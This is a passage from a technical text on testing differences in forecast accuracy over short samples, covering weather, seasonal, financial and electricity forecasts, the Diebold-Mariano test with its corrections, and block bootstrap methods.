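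One of Ashley's examples uses forecasts of quarterly growth in the Dow Jones share index over the 96 quarters from 1975 to 1998. A simple time-series model had an MSE 8% lower than a forecast of constant growth (p = 0.22 on the Diebold-Mariano test) and 16% lower than a forecast of no change (p = 0.06). The time-series model's errors had a correlation of 0.83 with those of each simple forecast, and Ashley's simulation gives a critical ratio of 1.21 for that correlation. Twenty-four years of data were therefore barely enough to test a 16% reduction in MSE.

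In another example, a much shorter period seemed sufficient. Two models of the US wheat market differed only in whether they used Chicago or Kansas City prices. Over 16 quarters, one had an MSE 19% lower than the other, and a bootstrap test gave a p-value between 0.003 and 0.03. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.99, so a significant difference over so few quarters was possible in principle. But both models had made an extreme error in the third quarter of 1996. When Ashley removed that quarter, the difference in MSE fell to 15% and the typical p-value rose to 0.08.

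### A weather model compared with itself

Weather forecasters have far more data than economists, but they look for much smaller improvements. *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores* (Geer, 2015) studied upgrades at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), many of which improve forecasts by less than 0.5%.

Geer ran three versions of the ECMWF system twice a day from January 2011 to July 2013, which gave up to 1,885 forecasts from each. The first was the control, and the second lacked one of seven similar satellite instruments that measure temperature. The third was scientifically identical to the control but ran on a different number of parallel processes, which changed the rounding of some sums. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, these tiny differences grew until its forecasts diverged from the control's, although neither version was better. Comparing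 these two versions shows how a significance test behaves when the null hypothesis is true.

The main score was the error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, about 5.5 km up, five days ahead in the northern hemisphere. Removing the instrument raised the average error by 0.18 metres, or 0.5%. The difference between paired scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8 metres, ten times the effect. Across all the forecasts, the effect was clearly significant. Geer divided the record into 31 blocks of 60 forecasts, about a month each. In nine of them, the system did as well or slightly better without the instrument. In the comparison with the identical system, block averages ranged from −0.4 to +0.7 metres, so a purely technical change could look like a 2% loss of accuracy in a single block. According to Geer, 60 forecasts can't establish a change of less than about 1% at day 5.

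Geer also used the identical system to check the t-test, pooling blocks from both hemispheres and two horizons to run 124 tests in which there was no true difference. About 95% of the t statistics should have been within ±2.0, but the range that contained 95% of them was about ±2.5. The discrepancy is explained by slight autocorrelation in the loss differences, which had a correlation of 0.15 between forecasts 12 hours apart and 0.07 between forecasts 24 hours apart. This makes the true standard error 1.22 times the ordinary standard error. The autocorrelation would have been much worse without pairing, since the control's own errors had a correlation of 0.76 from one forecast to the next.

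With that correction, a 0.5% change needs more than 400 forecasts to be significant, or about seven months at two a day. At that length the expected difference just reaches the threshold, so the power is only about 50%. For 80% power, the formula above gives twice as many forecasts.

Forecasting less often reduces the effect of autocorrelation but makes the test period longer. With one forecast a day instead of two, the correction factor falls from 1.22 to 1.07, so the test needs about 23% fewer forecasts. But the forecasts are twice as far apart, so the test period becomes about 50% longer. Geer also found that the correction is hard to estimate from the sample under test. With 360 forecasts, the estimated increase in the standard error could easily be anywhere from 12% to 31%. Geer therefore recommends a fixed value from a much longer record, which many forecasters could obtain from old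 forecasts.

### Testing AI weather models

Neural networks now compete with physics-based weather models, and their developers usually test them on one or a few years of forecasts. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced a Google DeepMind model, treats its test year, 2019, as a sample from infinitely many years with the same climate. The test estimates the difference in score between two models over all those years.

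A year of test data can be a small sample after correcting for autocorrelation. In *GraphCast* (2022), DeepMind compared an earlier model with ECMWF's physics-based model on 730 forecasts from 2018 and made this correction with an AR(2) model, which uses the two previous values instead of one. The effective sample size ranged from 16 to 501, depending on the variable and horizon. The smallest values were mostly at short horizons and high altitudes.

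In *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil*, Rowell and Kupssinskü (2026) applied the same kind of correction to 244 forecasts from four separate months, for the 500 hPa level over southern Brazil, and got effective sample sizes between 90 and 215. In July 2024, GraphCast's five-day RMSE there was 52% higher than the physics-based model's, the worst result in the study. But a paired test on the 61 July forecasts gave a p-value of 0.16, because the gap averaged 26 units with a standard deviation of 110.

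Rowell and Kupssinskü rely on the 52% figure instead and call it the more powerful diagnostic, because it pools all the grid points in the region. This argument is weak because neighbouring grid points lie under the same weather systems, so pooling them does not enlarge the sample of weather. The pooled RMSE was above 300 units for GraphCast and below 200 for its rival, a much larger gap than the average of 26 per forecast. A few very bad forecasts probably account for much of the deficit, since pooling squared errors gives them the most weight. If the true average gap is 26, the formula above gives about 230 forecasts for 80% power, or nearly four Julys. GraphCast may well have a problem with southern winters, but one July is not enough to establish it.

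Studies differ in whether and how they account for correlation between forecasts. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) uses the AR(1) formula for the effective sample size at each point on the map. Geer's results suggest that this correction is too small when forecasts start every 12 hours, because the correlation at 24 hours was about three times what an AR(1) model implies. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a paired t-test across starting dates, which in its standard form treats the dates as independent.

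Sample sizes also vary widely. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), on forecasts for several weeks ahead, includes one comparison over 26 weeks and others over 939 dates. Even if the 26 weeks were independent, a test would need a true gap of at least 0.55 standard deviations of the loss difference to have 80% power. With 939 independent dates, it would need a gap of at least 0.09 standard deviations.

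Splitting the results by location leaves each comparison with less data. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compares ECMWF's AI model with its physics-based one after statistically correcting both. The difference in average score was not significant at more than 70% of weather stations, but a test at a single station may have little power to detect a difference.

### Forty years of seasonal forecasts

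Seasonal forecasters have only one summer and one winter a year, so they test a new system with hindcasts, which are forecasts for past years made with only the information available at the time. Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*, calculated how many years of hindcasts such a test needs.

They compared two sets of summer temperature forecasts from the same climate model for the 17 years from 1993 to 2009. Forecast A started each year from average soil and snow conditions and forecast B from the actual ones. The score was the correlation between forecasts and observed temperatures. They then estimated the power by simulation, in these steps:

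1. Assume true values for the correlation of each forecast with the observations and for the correlation between the two forecasts.
2. Draw 17 artificial years of forecasts and observations with those correlations.
3. Test whether B has a higher correlation with the observations than A, at the 5% level.
4. Repeat 100,000 times and count how often the test is significant.

This method works for any score, including those with no simple formula. Siegert and colleagues used the correlations found in the real hindcasts as the assumed values.

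| Region | Correlation with observations, A | Correlation with observations, B | Correlation between A and B | Power with 17 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Europe | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 50% |
| East Asia | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 51% |
| Northeastern Brazil | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 98% |
| West Africa | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 54% |

In three of the four regions, a real improvement of the assumed size would go undetected about half the time. The West African row again shows how much pairing helps, because the improvement is tiny but the two forecasts are nearly identical. A common test that ignores the correlation between the forecasts never detected this improvement in the 100,000 simulations.

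Northeastern Brazil would need only about ten years for 80% power, but the other regions would need more than 40. Siegert and colleagues advise extending hindcasts to about 40 years. For the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pressure pattern that influences European winters, they estimate that detecting an increase in correlation from 0.1 to 0.4 would take 120 winters. All these figures assume that the true improvements are as large as those seen in 17 years. A sample that small can easily overstate them, and if it does, even 40 years will be too few.

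### When only rare events count

For some forecasts, most days in the test period carry almost no information. Banks forecast value-at-risk, a loss that the next day's loss should exceed only rarely, such as 2.5% of the time. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows that when two such forecasts are compared with a standard score, the difference between their scores is known in advance for every day when the loss exceeds neither forecast. Only exceedances, the days when the loss exceeds at least one forecast, can show which forecast is better, so their number is the effective sample size.

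A 250-day test period at the 2.5% level contains about six exceedances. Prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, also produce few misses. A comparison of 99% intervals over 10,000 days depends mostly on about a hundred misses. Coelho proves that, for some pairs of forecasts, every valid test needs a certain number of misses, however rare they are. For these pairs, going from 90% to 99% intervals makes misses ten times rarer and so multiplies the required test period by about ten.

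*Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) similarly recommends test periods of several years, but notes that the market is more likely to change during a longer test. In its simulations, with up to two years of data and levels of 1% or 2.5%, the standard tests had little power against models that underestimated the risk.

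## Testing the difference: the Diebold-Mariano test

Researchers comparing forecasts now routinely report a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It divides the mean loss difference by an estimate of its standard error and checks whether the result is further from zero than would normally happen by chance. The test is simple on a long test set, but on a short one the standard error is hard to estimate, and different estimates can lead to different conclusions about the same forecasts.

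### Choosing the loss and checking the differences

The analyst should choose the loss before seeing any scores, because the ranking can depend on it, as in the earlier example of four daily prices. Trying both losses and reporting the smaller p-value gives two chances of a false positive, but the p-value accounts for only one. For the same reason, the analyst should choose in advance the number of lags in the variance estimate and whether to use a two-sided test, which looks for a gap in either direction, or a one-sided test, which looks for a gap in only one.

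The running example uses absolute error as the loss. Over its 90 one-day-ahead forecasts, the loss difference has a mean of 0.5 euros in B's favour, a standard deviation of 3 euros and a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.4.

The loss differences should also be roughly stationary, which here means that their expected value stays the same throughout the test period, the covariance between two of them depends only on how far apart they are in time, and their variance is finite and above zero. Diebold accepts that no economic series meets these conditions exactly. He recommends plotting the loss differences, looking at their autocorrelations, and testing for trends, breaks and unit roots. A series with a unit root behaves like a random walk and does not return to a fixed mean.

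The losses need not be stationary, because increases common to both models cancel out in the difference. But if A's absolute errors are always 5% larger than B's, the difference in absolute error doubles when the errors double. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, by Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, shows that when the mean loss difference varies over time, the standard test's false-rejection rate tends to zero in long samples, so the test is too conservative. For loss differences whose variance changes over time, *Tests for equal forecast accuracy under heteroskedasticity* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2024) develops versions of the test that can have more power. These versions gave stronger evidence than the original test that forecasts of the dollar-sterling exchange rate differed in accuracy.

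### Why forecasts several steps ahead have correlated errors

Suppose a price is a random walk with daily shocks $\varepsilon_t$, and a model forecasts it three days ahead. The best forecast is today's price, and its error is the sum of the next three shocks. The errors of the forecasts made today and tomorrow are

$$e_{t+3} = \varepsilon_{t+1} + \varepsilon_{t+2} + \varepsilon_{t+3} \qquad e_{t+4} = \varepsilon_{t+2} + \varepsilon_{t+3} + \varepsilon_{t+4}$$

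Errors one day apart share two of their three shocks, so they have a correlation of 2/3. Errors two days apart share one shock and have a correlation of 1/3. Errors three days apart share none.

The errors of optimal forecasts $h$ steps ahead can be correlated up to lag $h-1$ but not beyond. Diebold and Mariano therefore proposed using $h-1$ autocovariances to estimate the long-run variance, which means six for forecasts a week ahead and none for forecasts one day ahead.

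The $h-1$ rule depends on the forecasts being optimal, which is doubtful in most comparisons. Under squared loss, two different forecasts made from the same information can't both be optimal. Diebold names suboptimal forecasts as the most obvious source of autocorrelation in the loss differences. Volatility can also cause autocorrelation, because uncorrelated errors may still be large for several days in a row. The loss differences in the running example are correlated even though the forecasts are for one day ahead, and the rule would leave this correlation out.

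### Computing the statistic

The test estimates the autocovariance of the loss differences at lag $k$, adds up the autocovariances, and divides the mean by the resulting standard error:

$$\hat\gamma_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=k+1}^{n}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-k}-\bar d) \qquad \hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k \qquad DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/n}}$$

If the expected loss difference is zero and the test period is long, the DM statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so the 5% threshold is again ±1.96.

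Regressing $d_t$ on a constant gives the same statistic if the standard errors use the same variance estimate. Diebold points out that the analyst can add variables to this regression, such as a recession indicator, to see when one forecast does better. Giacomini and White developed this idea into their own test.

Many analysts replace the plain sum of autocovariances with a Bartlett window, which gives less weight to longer lags. With $K$ lags, the estimate is

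$$\hat\omega^2_B = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{k}{K+1}\right)\hat\gamma_k$$

With three lags, the weights are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. In the running example, the autocorrelations at those lags are 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064 if they follow the AR(1) pattern exactly. The weighted sum is 0.396, so the long-run variance is 9 × (1 + 2 × 0.396), or about 16.1.

| Variance estimate | Long-run variance | Standard error (euros) | DM statistic | Two-sided p-value | DM statistic if the gap were 0.7 euros |
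|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lags | 9.0 | 0.32 | 1.58 | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Bartlett window, three lags | 16.1 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 0.24 | 1.65 |
| Full AR(1) formula | 21.0 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 1.45 |

A gap of 0.5 euros is not significant in any row. With a gap of 0.7 euros, B would be significantly better in the test without lags but not in the other two. If the AR(1) standard error is correct, the one without lags is about a third too small, and a test using it would wrongly find a difference about 19% of the time when the models are equally good. With the three-lag Bartlett window, the rate would be about 8%. The AR(1) formula is right only if the correlation follows that pattern, and an analyst can't be sure of that from 90 days of data.

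Common software uses no lags for one-step forecasts. Nguyen (2026), in *corrscore*, describes a Python version of the test that uses the same formulas as `dm.test` in R's `forecast` package. The Python version has a default horizon of 1, which makes the calculation an ordinary paired t-test. Nguyen warns against using that test for autocorrelated scores. The t-test would give 1.58 in the running example. A user who forgets to change the default for week-ahead forecasts also gets no lags, although those errors overlap by six days.

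Software can also contain errors that are harder to notice. An early version of Nguyen's package divided each autocovariance by $n-k$ instead of $n$. With 16 forecasts, this makes the autocovariance at lag 3 about 23% larger. The mistake had no effect at a horizon of 1, so Nguyen found it only when comparing the results with R's at longer horizons.

### The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction

The autocovariances measure deviations from the mean of the sample itself, which tends to lie closer to the observations than the true mean does. This makes the estimated long-run variance too small on average, and the DM statistic too large. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying the statistic by a factor that approximately corrects this bias:

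$$DM^{*} = DM \times \sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

With 16 forecasts made four steps ahead, the fraction is (16 + 1 − 8 + 0.75)/16, or 0.609. The factor is its square root, 0.78, so the correction shrinks the statistic by 22%. With 90 forecasts, the factor is 0.93 at a horizon of 7 and 0.994 at a horizon of 1.

They also recommended comparing the result to Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. For 16 forecasts, this raises the 5% threshold from 1.96 to 2.13. With both changes, the uncorrected statistic must exceed 2.13/0.78, or 2.73, to be significant.

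### When the estimated variance is negative

The estimated long-run variance can be negative when it is a plain sum of estimated autocovariances. Suppose four loss differences are 2, −1, 3 and −2, from forecasts made two steps ahead. Their mean is 0.5, so $\hat\gamma_0$ is 4.25 and $\hat\gamma_1$ is −3.06. The estimated long-run variance is $\hat\gamma_0 + 2\hat\gamma_1$ = 4.25 − 6.13 = −1.88. The Diebold-Mariano statistic requires the square root of this estimate, so it can't be computed.

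Diebold and Mariano knew of this problem but expected it to be rare. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, point out that the early evidence came from forecasts at most two steps ahead. They simulated 10,000 pairs of error series for each combination of sample size and horizon, with both forecasts equally accurate under squared loss. The table shows how often the variance estimate was negative when the errors had no autocorrelation.

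| Horizon | 8 forecasts | 16 forecasts | 32 forecasts | 64 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 42.2% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

Negative variance estimates were less common when the errors were autocorrelated. Even with strong autocorrelation, though, 12% of samples of 16 forecasts gave a negative estimate at a horizon of 6. Harvey and colleagues also ran simulations modelled on a published study of euro-area inflation. About 15% of the estimates were negative with 25 forecasts made two years ahead, and about a third were negative with 21 forecasts made three years ahead.

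Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero. This makes the statistic infinite, so a two-sided test always rejects. Harvey and colleagues compared this rule with a cautious one that never rejects when the estimate is negative. They also tried a periodogram-based estimate, which can't be negative. The next table shows how often each version rejected equally accurate forecasts at the 10% level, so every value should be 10%. The errors were strongly autocorrelated at horizons above 1, and the first two versions include the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction.

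| Forecasts | Horizon | Negative estimate counts as a rejection | Negative estimate counts as no rejection | Periodogram estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| 16 | 4 | 20.7% | 16.0% | 10.1% |
| 16 | 6 | 27.7% | 15.6% | 11.8% |
| 32 | 4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 9.7% |
| 32 | 6 | 18.7% | 16.3% | 10.7% |
| 64 | 6 | 13.6% | 13.5% | 10.0% |

The corrected test is accurate for one-step-ahead forecasts, even with 16 of them, but at longer horizons it rejects too often under either rule. These figures are a better guide than the 1997 simulations, which, according to Harvey and colleagues, did not handle negative variance estimates correctly.

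A test also has to detect real differences. With 16 one-step forecasts and one model's expected MSE seven times the other's, the corrected test detected the difference 82% of the time and the periodogram test 66% of the time. At a horizon of 6 with no autocorrelation in the errors, the periodogram test did better, with a detection rate of 63% against 44% for the corrected test with the cautious rule. These rates are adjusted for the tests' different rates of false rejection. Harvey and colleagues therefore recommend the corrected test for one-step forecasts and the periodogram test for longer horizons.

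Their advice about one-step forecasts comes from simulations in which successive errors were independent. It doesn't apply to the running example, where the autocorrelation of 0.4 would make the corrected test reject too often.

### Thresholds that allow for an uncertain variance

The threshold of 1.96 is derived for a sample so long that the estimated variance practically equals the true one. With 40 or 90 forecasts, the estimate can be far off, and when it is too low, the statistic is too large. Fixed-smoothing methods account for this uncertainty in the threshold. Their calculation holds the amount of smoothing in the variance estimate fixed as the sample grows, so the uncertainty never disappears. The resulting thresholds are higher and depend on how the analyst estimated the variance.

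The periodogram estimate works particularly well with this approach. The periodogram measures how strongly a series follows a wave that completes a given number of cycles over the test period. The estimate averages the $m$ slowest waves, because slow swings are what make the mean of a short sample unreliable:

$$\hat\omega^2_P = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t\cos\frac{2\pi jt}{n}\right)^2+\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t\sin\frac{2\pi jt}{n}\right)^2\right]$$

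Each wave contributes two squared terms, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so with $m$ waves the DM statistic approximately follows Student's t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. If $m$ is 4, the 5% threshold is 2.31.

Coroneo and Iacone, in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, ran simulations similar to Diebold and Mariano's. They generated 10,000 pairs of equally accurate forecasts for each setting, with sample sizes of 40 and 120 (10 and 30 years of quarterly data). Errors at a horizon of $h$ were correlated up to lag $h-1$. The table gives the false-rejection rates at the 5% level. Its second and third result columns use the same Bartlett statistic with different thresholds.

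| Forecasts | Horizon | Original DM test, normal threshold | Bartlett, normal threshold | Bartlett, fixed-smoothing threshold | Periodogram, fixed-smoothing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 7.5% | 10.9% | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| 40 | 4 | 11.5% | 12.1% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| 40 | 6 | 17.3% | 13.3% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| 120 | 2 | 5.8% | 7.6% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| 120 | 6 | 8.5% | 9.7% | 6.1% | 4.4% |

With 40 forecasts made six steps ahead, the original test rejected more than three times as often as it should have. The new thresholds alone more than halved the error rate of the Bartlett test in the same setting. They reduced power only slightly when smoothing was moderate. Coroneo and Iacone recommend setting the Bartlett bandwidth to the square root of the number of forecasts and $m$ to the cube root of that number, both rounded down.

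For the 90 days of the running example, those rules give a Bartlett bandwidth of 9 (eight lags) and an $m$ of 4. If the autocorrelations follow the AR(1) pattern, the Bartlett statistic is 1.09 against a threshold of about 2.26, and the periodogram statistic is about 1.06 against 2.31. The periodogram test would require an observed gap of about 1.1 euros for significance, compared with 0.95 in the earlier calculation, which treated the variance as known.

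### When the differences are strongly correlated

Fixed-smoothing thresholds stop working if the loss differences are too strongly autocorrelated for the sample length. In the working-paper version of *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2021) simulated loss differences that follow an AR(1) process, as in the running example, and applied the periodogram test at the 5% level. The forecasts were equally accurate in half of the simulations, and in the other half the expected loss difference equalled one standard deviation of the daily shock.

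| Autocorrelation | 50 forecasts, equal accuracy | 50 forecasts, real difference | 100 forecasts, equal accuracy | 100 forecasts, real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 100% | 5.1% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 87.4% | 5.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.75 | 10.4% | 50.4% | 7.9% | 69.4% |
| 0.9 | 25.4% | 37.6% | 18.2% | 36.7% |
| 0.99 | 72.7% | 73.1% | 67.3% | 67.8% |

The table shows that the test is safe to use at an autocorrelation of 0.4 over 90 days. At 0.9, it finds a significant difference between equally accurate forecasts about a fifth of the time, and it misses more than half of the real differences. At 0.99, it rejects about equally often whether or not there is a difference, so a significant result isn't evidence of one.

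Averaging more waves increases the false-rejection rate, because the faster waves contain less of the slow movement that the estimate is meant to measure. With 50 forecasts and an autocorrelation of 0.5, raising $m$ from 3 to 13 increased the rate from 6.1% to 15.7%.

Strong autocorrelation often arises when the rival forecast is poor. A forecast that stays constant while the series drifts away from it will be wrong in the same direction for a long time. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2025) gives an example using euro-area inflation over the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. It compares an AR(1) model with the average inflation rate over a rolling ten-year window. Two quarters ahead, the model's MSE was 0.35 and the rolling average's was 1.02.

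The loss differences had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.83. By the AR(1) formula, the 44 quarters carried about as much information as four independent ones. The test result depended on the bandwidth. The statistic was 2.84 with a Bartlett bandwidth of 2 and 2.42 with a bandwidth of 3, both significant at the 5% level, but it fell to 1.92 with a bandwidth of 6 and was no longer significant. Coroneo and Iacone disregard the results for the shortest bandwidths because they are most prone to false rejections.

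They conclude that it can be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor one than to show that it beats one nearly as good. A constant or a long-run average is a convenient benchmark, but a forecast may fail to beat it significantly because the benchmark's errors are persistent. They suggest using a unit-root test to check for this problem, but the test has little power in short samples. In their example, it failed to rule out a unit root for some series that they still judged to be merely persistent.

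### Twenty-four hours forecast at once

In many electricity markets, a single auction sets the prices for all 24 hours of the next day, so forecasters issue all 24 forecasts at once from the same information. Ninety days provide 2,160 hourly loss differences, but they are far from independent. If every pair of hours on the same day had a correlation of 0.5, a test that treated the hours as independent would use a standard error about 3.5 times too small. The differences may also have a different mean and variance at 3 a.m. than at 7 p.m., which would violate the stationarity assumption.

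One of the two solutions to this problem that Lago and colleagues recommend is to run a separate test for each hour of the day, using one observation per day, and count the hours in which one model is significantly better. This can show, for example, that one model is better overnight and the other during the evening peak.

The number of significant hours is easy to overinterpret, because each of the 24 tests can give a false positive. If the models were equally good, an average of 1.2 tests would be significant at the 5% level. The chance of at least one would be 71% if the tests were independent. Neighbouring hours have similar weather and demand, so false positives tend to cluster, and "significantly better in nine hours" may mean that the model happened to forecast well on one run of evenings.

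The alternative is one test on a daily loss difference that combines all the hours. For model A on day $d$, let $\varepsilon_{A,d,h}$ be the error for hour $h$. Then

$$\Delta_d = \|\varepsilon_{A,d}\|_p - \|\varepsilon_{B,d}\|_p \qquad \|\varepsilon_{A,d}\|_p = \left(\sum_{h=1}^{24}|\varepsilon_{A,d,h}|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$, the daily loss is the sum of the 24 absolute errors, so the test compares the two models' MAEs. With $p=2$, it is the square root of the sum of squared errors, and the model with the lower average loss can have the higher RMSE. Suppose model A's daily losses over two days are 10 and 50, and model B's are 28 and 38. A has the lower average, 30 against 33, but B has the lower RMSE, because squaring gives more weight to A's bad day. An analyst who reports RMSE should run the test on the daily sum of squared errors, without the root.

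Lago and colleagues also prefer two one-sided tests, one in each direction, to a single two-sided test. If the analyst runs both at the 5% level and the forecasts are equally good, there is a 10% chance that one of the tests rejects the hypothesis of equal accuracy. In the running example, the one-sided p-value is 0.06 for the statistic of 1.58 and 0.15 for the statistic of 1.04.

Lago and colleagues' formula divides by the ordinary standard deviation of the loss differences and includes no lags. Combining the 24 hours into one number deals with the correlation within each day but not between days, so the test still needs a long-run variance estimate like the ones above.

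## Bootstrap comparisons and their limits on short data

The Diebold-Mariano test has a simple formula because its statistic is an average of daily loss differences. Many comparisons instead report scores such as a ratio of two RMSEs, whose standard error is harder to derive. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of almost any score by recomputing it on artificial test periods built from the real one, but on a short test set it tends to underestimate that uncertainty.

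### Resampling days

The bootstrap uses a single test period to estimate how much the mean loss difference would vary over other periods of the same length. If the 90 observed loss differences are typical of the process, drawing from them at random is much like drawing from the process itself. Each resample therefore consists of 90 days drawn at random from the 90, with replacement, and their loss differences are averaged. Some days appear several times in a resample, and about 37% don't appear at all. This is repeated, say, 2,000 times, and the standard deviation of the 2,000 averages is the bootstrap standard error.

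For the mean of independent observations, the bootstrap standard error is almost the same as the one from the textbook formula. Efron and Gong (1983) show that it is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, a difference of about 0.6% for 90 days.

The resampling has to be paired, so that each time a day is drawn, both models' errors for that day are used. In the running example, the two models' absolute errors have a correlation of 0.92. Drawing days separately for each model would remove that correlation and raise the standard error of the difference from 0.32 euros to about 1.12 euros.

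### Ratios, skill scores and quantile scores

A skill score is one minus the ratio of a model's average loss to that of a reference forecast. The uncertainty of this ratio is hard to express in a formula because the numerator and denominator vary together, and the usual approximation is poor when a few days dominate both. A paired bootstrap avoids the formula by recalculating the ratio on each resample.

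Suppose two models forecast the 90% quantile of a price, the level that the price has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The standard quantile loss is 0.9 for every euro the price is above the forecast and 0.1 for every euro it is below. Each model's score is the mean of these losses, so the Diebold-Mariano test can test the difference between the two scores. A bootstrap is more convenient for the ratio of the two scores, or for a score that isn't a mean, such as the 95th percentile of the absolute errors.

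The earlier example of 60 days with two price spikes is simple enough to work out exactly. Model A misses by 4 euros on ordinary days and 40 on spike days, while model B misses by 5 and 30. A's RMSE is 1.13 times B's. The ratio in a resample depends only on how many spike days the resample includes.

| Spike days in the resample | Share of resamples | RMSE of A divided by RMSE of B |
|---|---|---|
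| 0 | 13% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.03 |
| 2 | 28% | 1.13 |
| 3 | 18% | 1.18 |
| 4 | 9% | 1.21 |
| 5 or more | 5% | 1.23 or more |

The middle 95% of these ratios runs from 0.80 to 1.23, so the 60 days are not enough to tell which model has the lower RMSE. The interval extends further below 1.13 than above it, which a standard error alone would not show.

### Why single days are not enough

Drawing days one at a time breaks up runs of similar days. If B did better throughout a cold week, those seven days are scattered across the resample. The resampled series has no autocorrelation, so its mean varies as if the 90 days were independent. In the running example, the bootstrap standard error is about 0.32 euros, while the AR(1) formula gives 0.48. The interval for the gap runs from about −0.12 to 1.12 euros instead of −0.45 to 1.45. This is the same mistake as running the Diebold-Mariano test without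 lags, and it leads to the same false-positive rate of about 19%. *Bootstrap methods for statistical inference. Part I* uses the comparison of two weather or climate models as an example where the standard bootstrap is not appropriate, because the series are usually strongly dependent.

The remedy is to resample runs of consecutive days, which keep their correlation. Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, describe two of the common versions as a single algorithm:

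1. Join the last day of the test period to the first, so that the days form a circle.
2. Pick a starting day at random.
3. Choose a block length and copy that many consecutive days, with both models' losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the resample has as many days as the original, cutting the last block short if necessary.
5. Compute the score on the resample, and start again for the next one.

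The **circular bootstrap** uses the same block length every time. The **stationary bootstrap** draws each length at random from a geometric distribution. With an average length of ten days, it copies the next day nine times out of ten and otherwise jumps to a random day. The older **moving-block bootstrap** skips step 1 and uses only blocks that fit inside the record, so 90 days give 81 possible ten-day blocks. Days near either end belong to fewer of these blocks, so the resampled means do not centre exactly on the original mean. Joining the ends avoids this problem.

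Random block lengths make the stationary bootstrap's variance estimate noisier but, according to Politis and White, less sensitive to a badly chosen length. Their 2004 article overstated the noise because it relied on another author's faulty formula. Patton, Politis and White (2008), in *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"*, calculate that the circular bootstrap's mean squared error is about 76% of the stationary bootstrap's when each uses its best block length in a long sample. The original article gave a figure between 33% and 48%.

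### Choosing the block length

The bootstrap breaks the correlation between loss differences wherever two blocks join, so longer blocks preserve more of it, but fewer of them fit in the test period. *Fixed-b Subsampling and Block Bootstrap* (Shao and Politis, 2012) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. The next table gives the circular bootstrap's standard error for 90 loss differences that follow the AR(1) process of the running example, calculated from the average variance estimate over many such test periods. The true standard error is 0.48.

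| Block length (days) | Separate blocks in 90 days | Bootstrap standard error (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 45 | 2 | 0.33 |

No block length gives the right standard error. Ten-day blocks come closest, but 90 days contain only nine separate blocks of that length, and the 81 or 90 overlapping blocks are made of the same days. Nine blocks behave much like nine observations, so Efron and Gong's small correction becomes large, and the variance is about a ninth too low. A 90-day block copies the whole period, so every resample has the same mean and the standard error is zero.

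Politis and White derive the best length from the error in the estimated long-run variance. For a block length $b$, the bias is about $-G/b$ and the variance about $Db/n$, so

$$\text{MSE}(b) \approx \frac{G^2}{b^2} + \frac{Db}{n} \qquad b_{\text{opt}} = \left(\frac{2G^2 n}{D}\right)^{1/3} \qquad G = 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,\gamma_k$$

For circular and moving blocks, $D$ is $\frac{4}{3}\omega^4$, and for the stationary bootstrap the corrected value is $2\omega^4$. The best block length grows with the cube root of the sample size, so a test period eight times longer needs blocks twice as long.

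If the loss differences follow an AR(1) process, the formula gives circular blocks of three days for a 90-day test at an autocorrelation of 0.2, five days at 0.4 and eight days at 0.6. All three autocorrelations are plausible for the running example. At 0.4, ten-day blocks have a slightly smaller bias than five-day blocks, but five-day blocks are best by this criterion because their estimate is less noisy. Its standard deviation is about 27% of the true long-run variance, compared with 38% for ten-day blocks.

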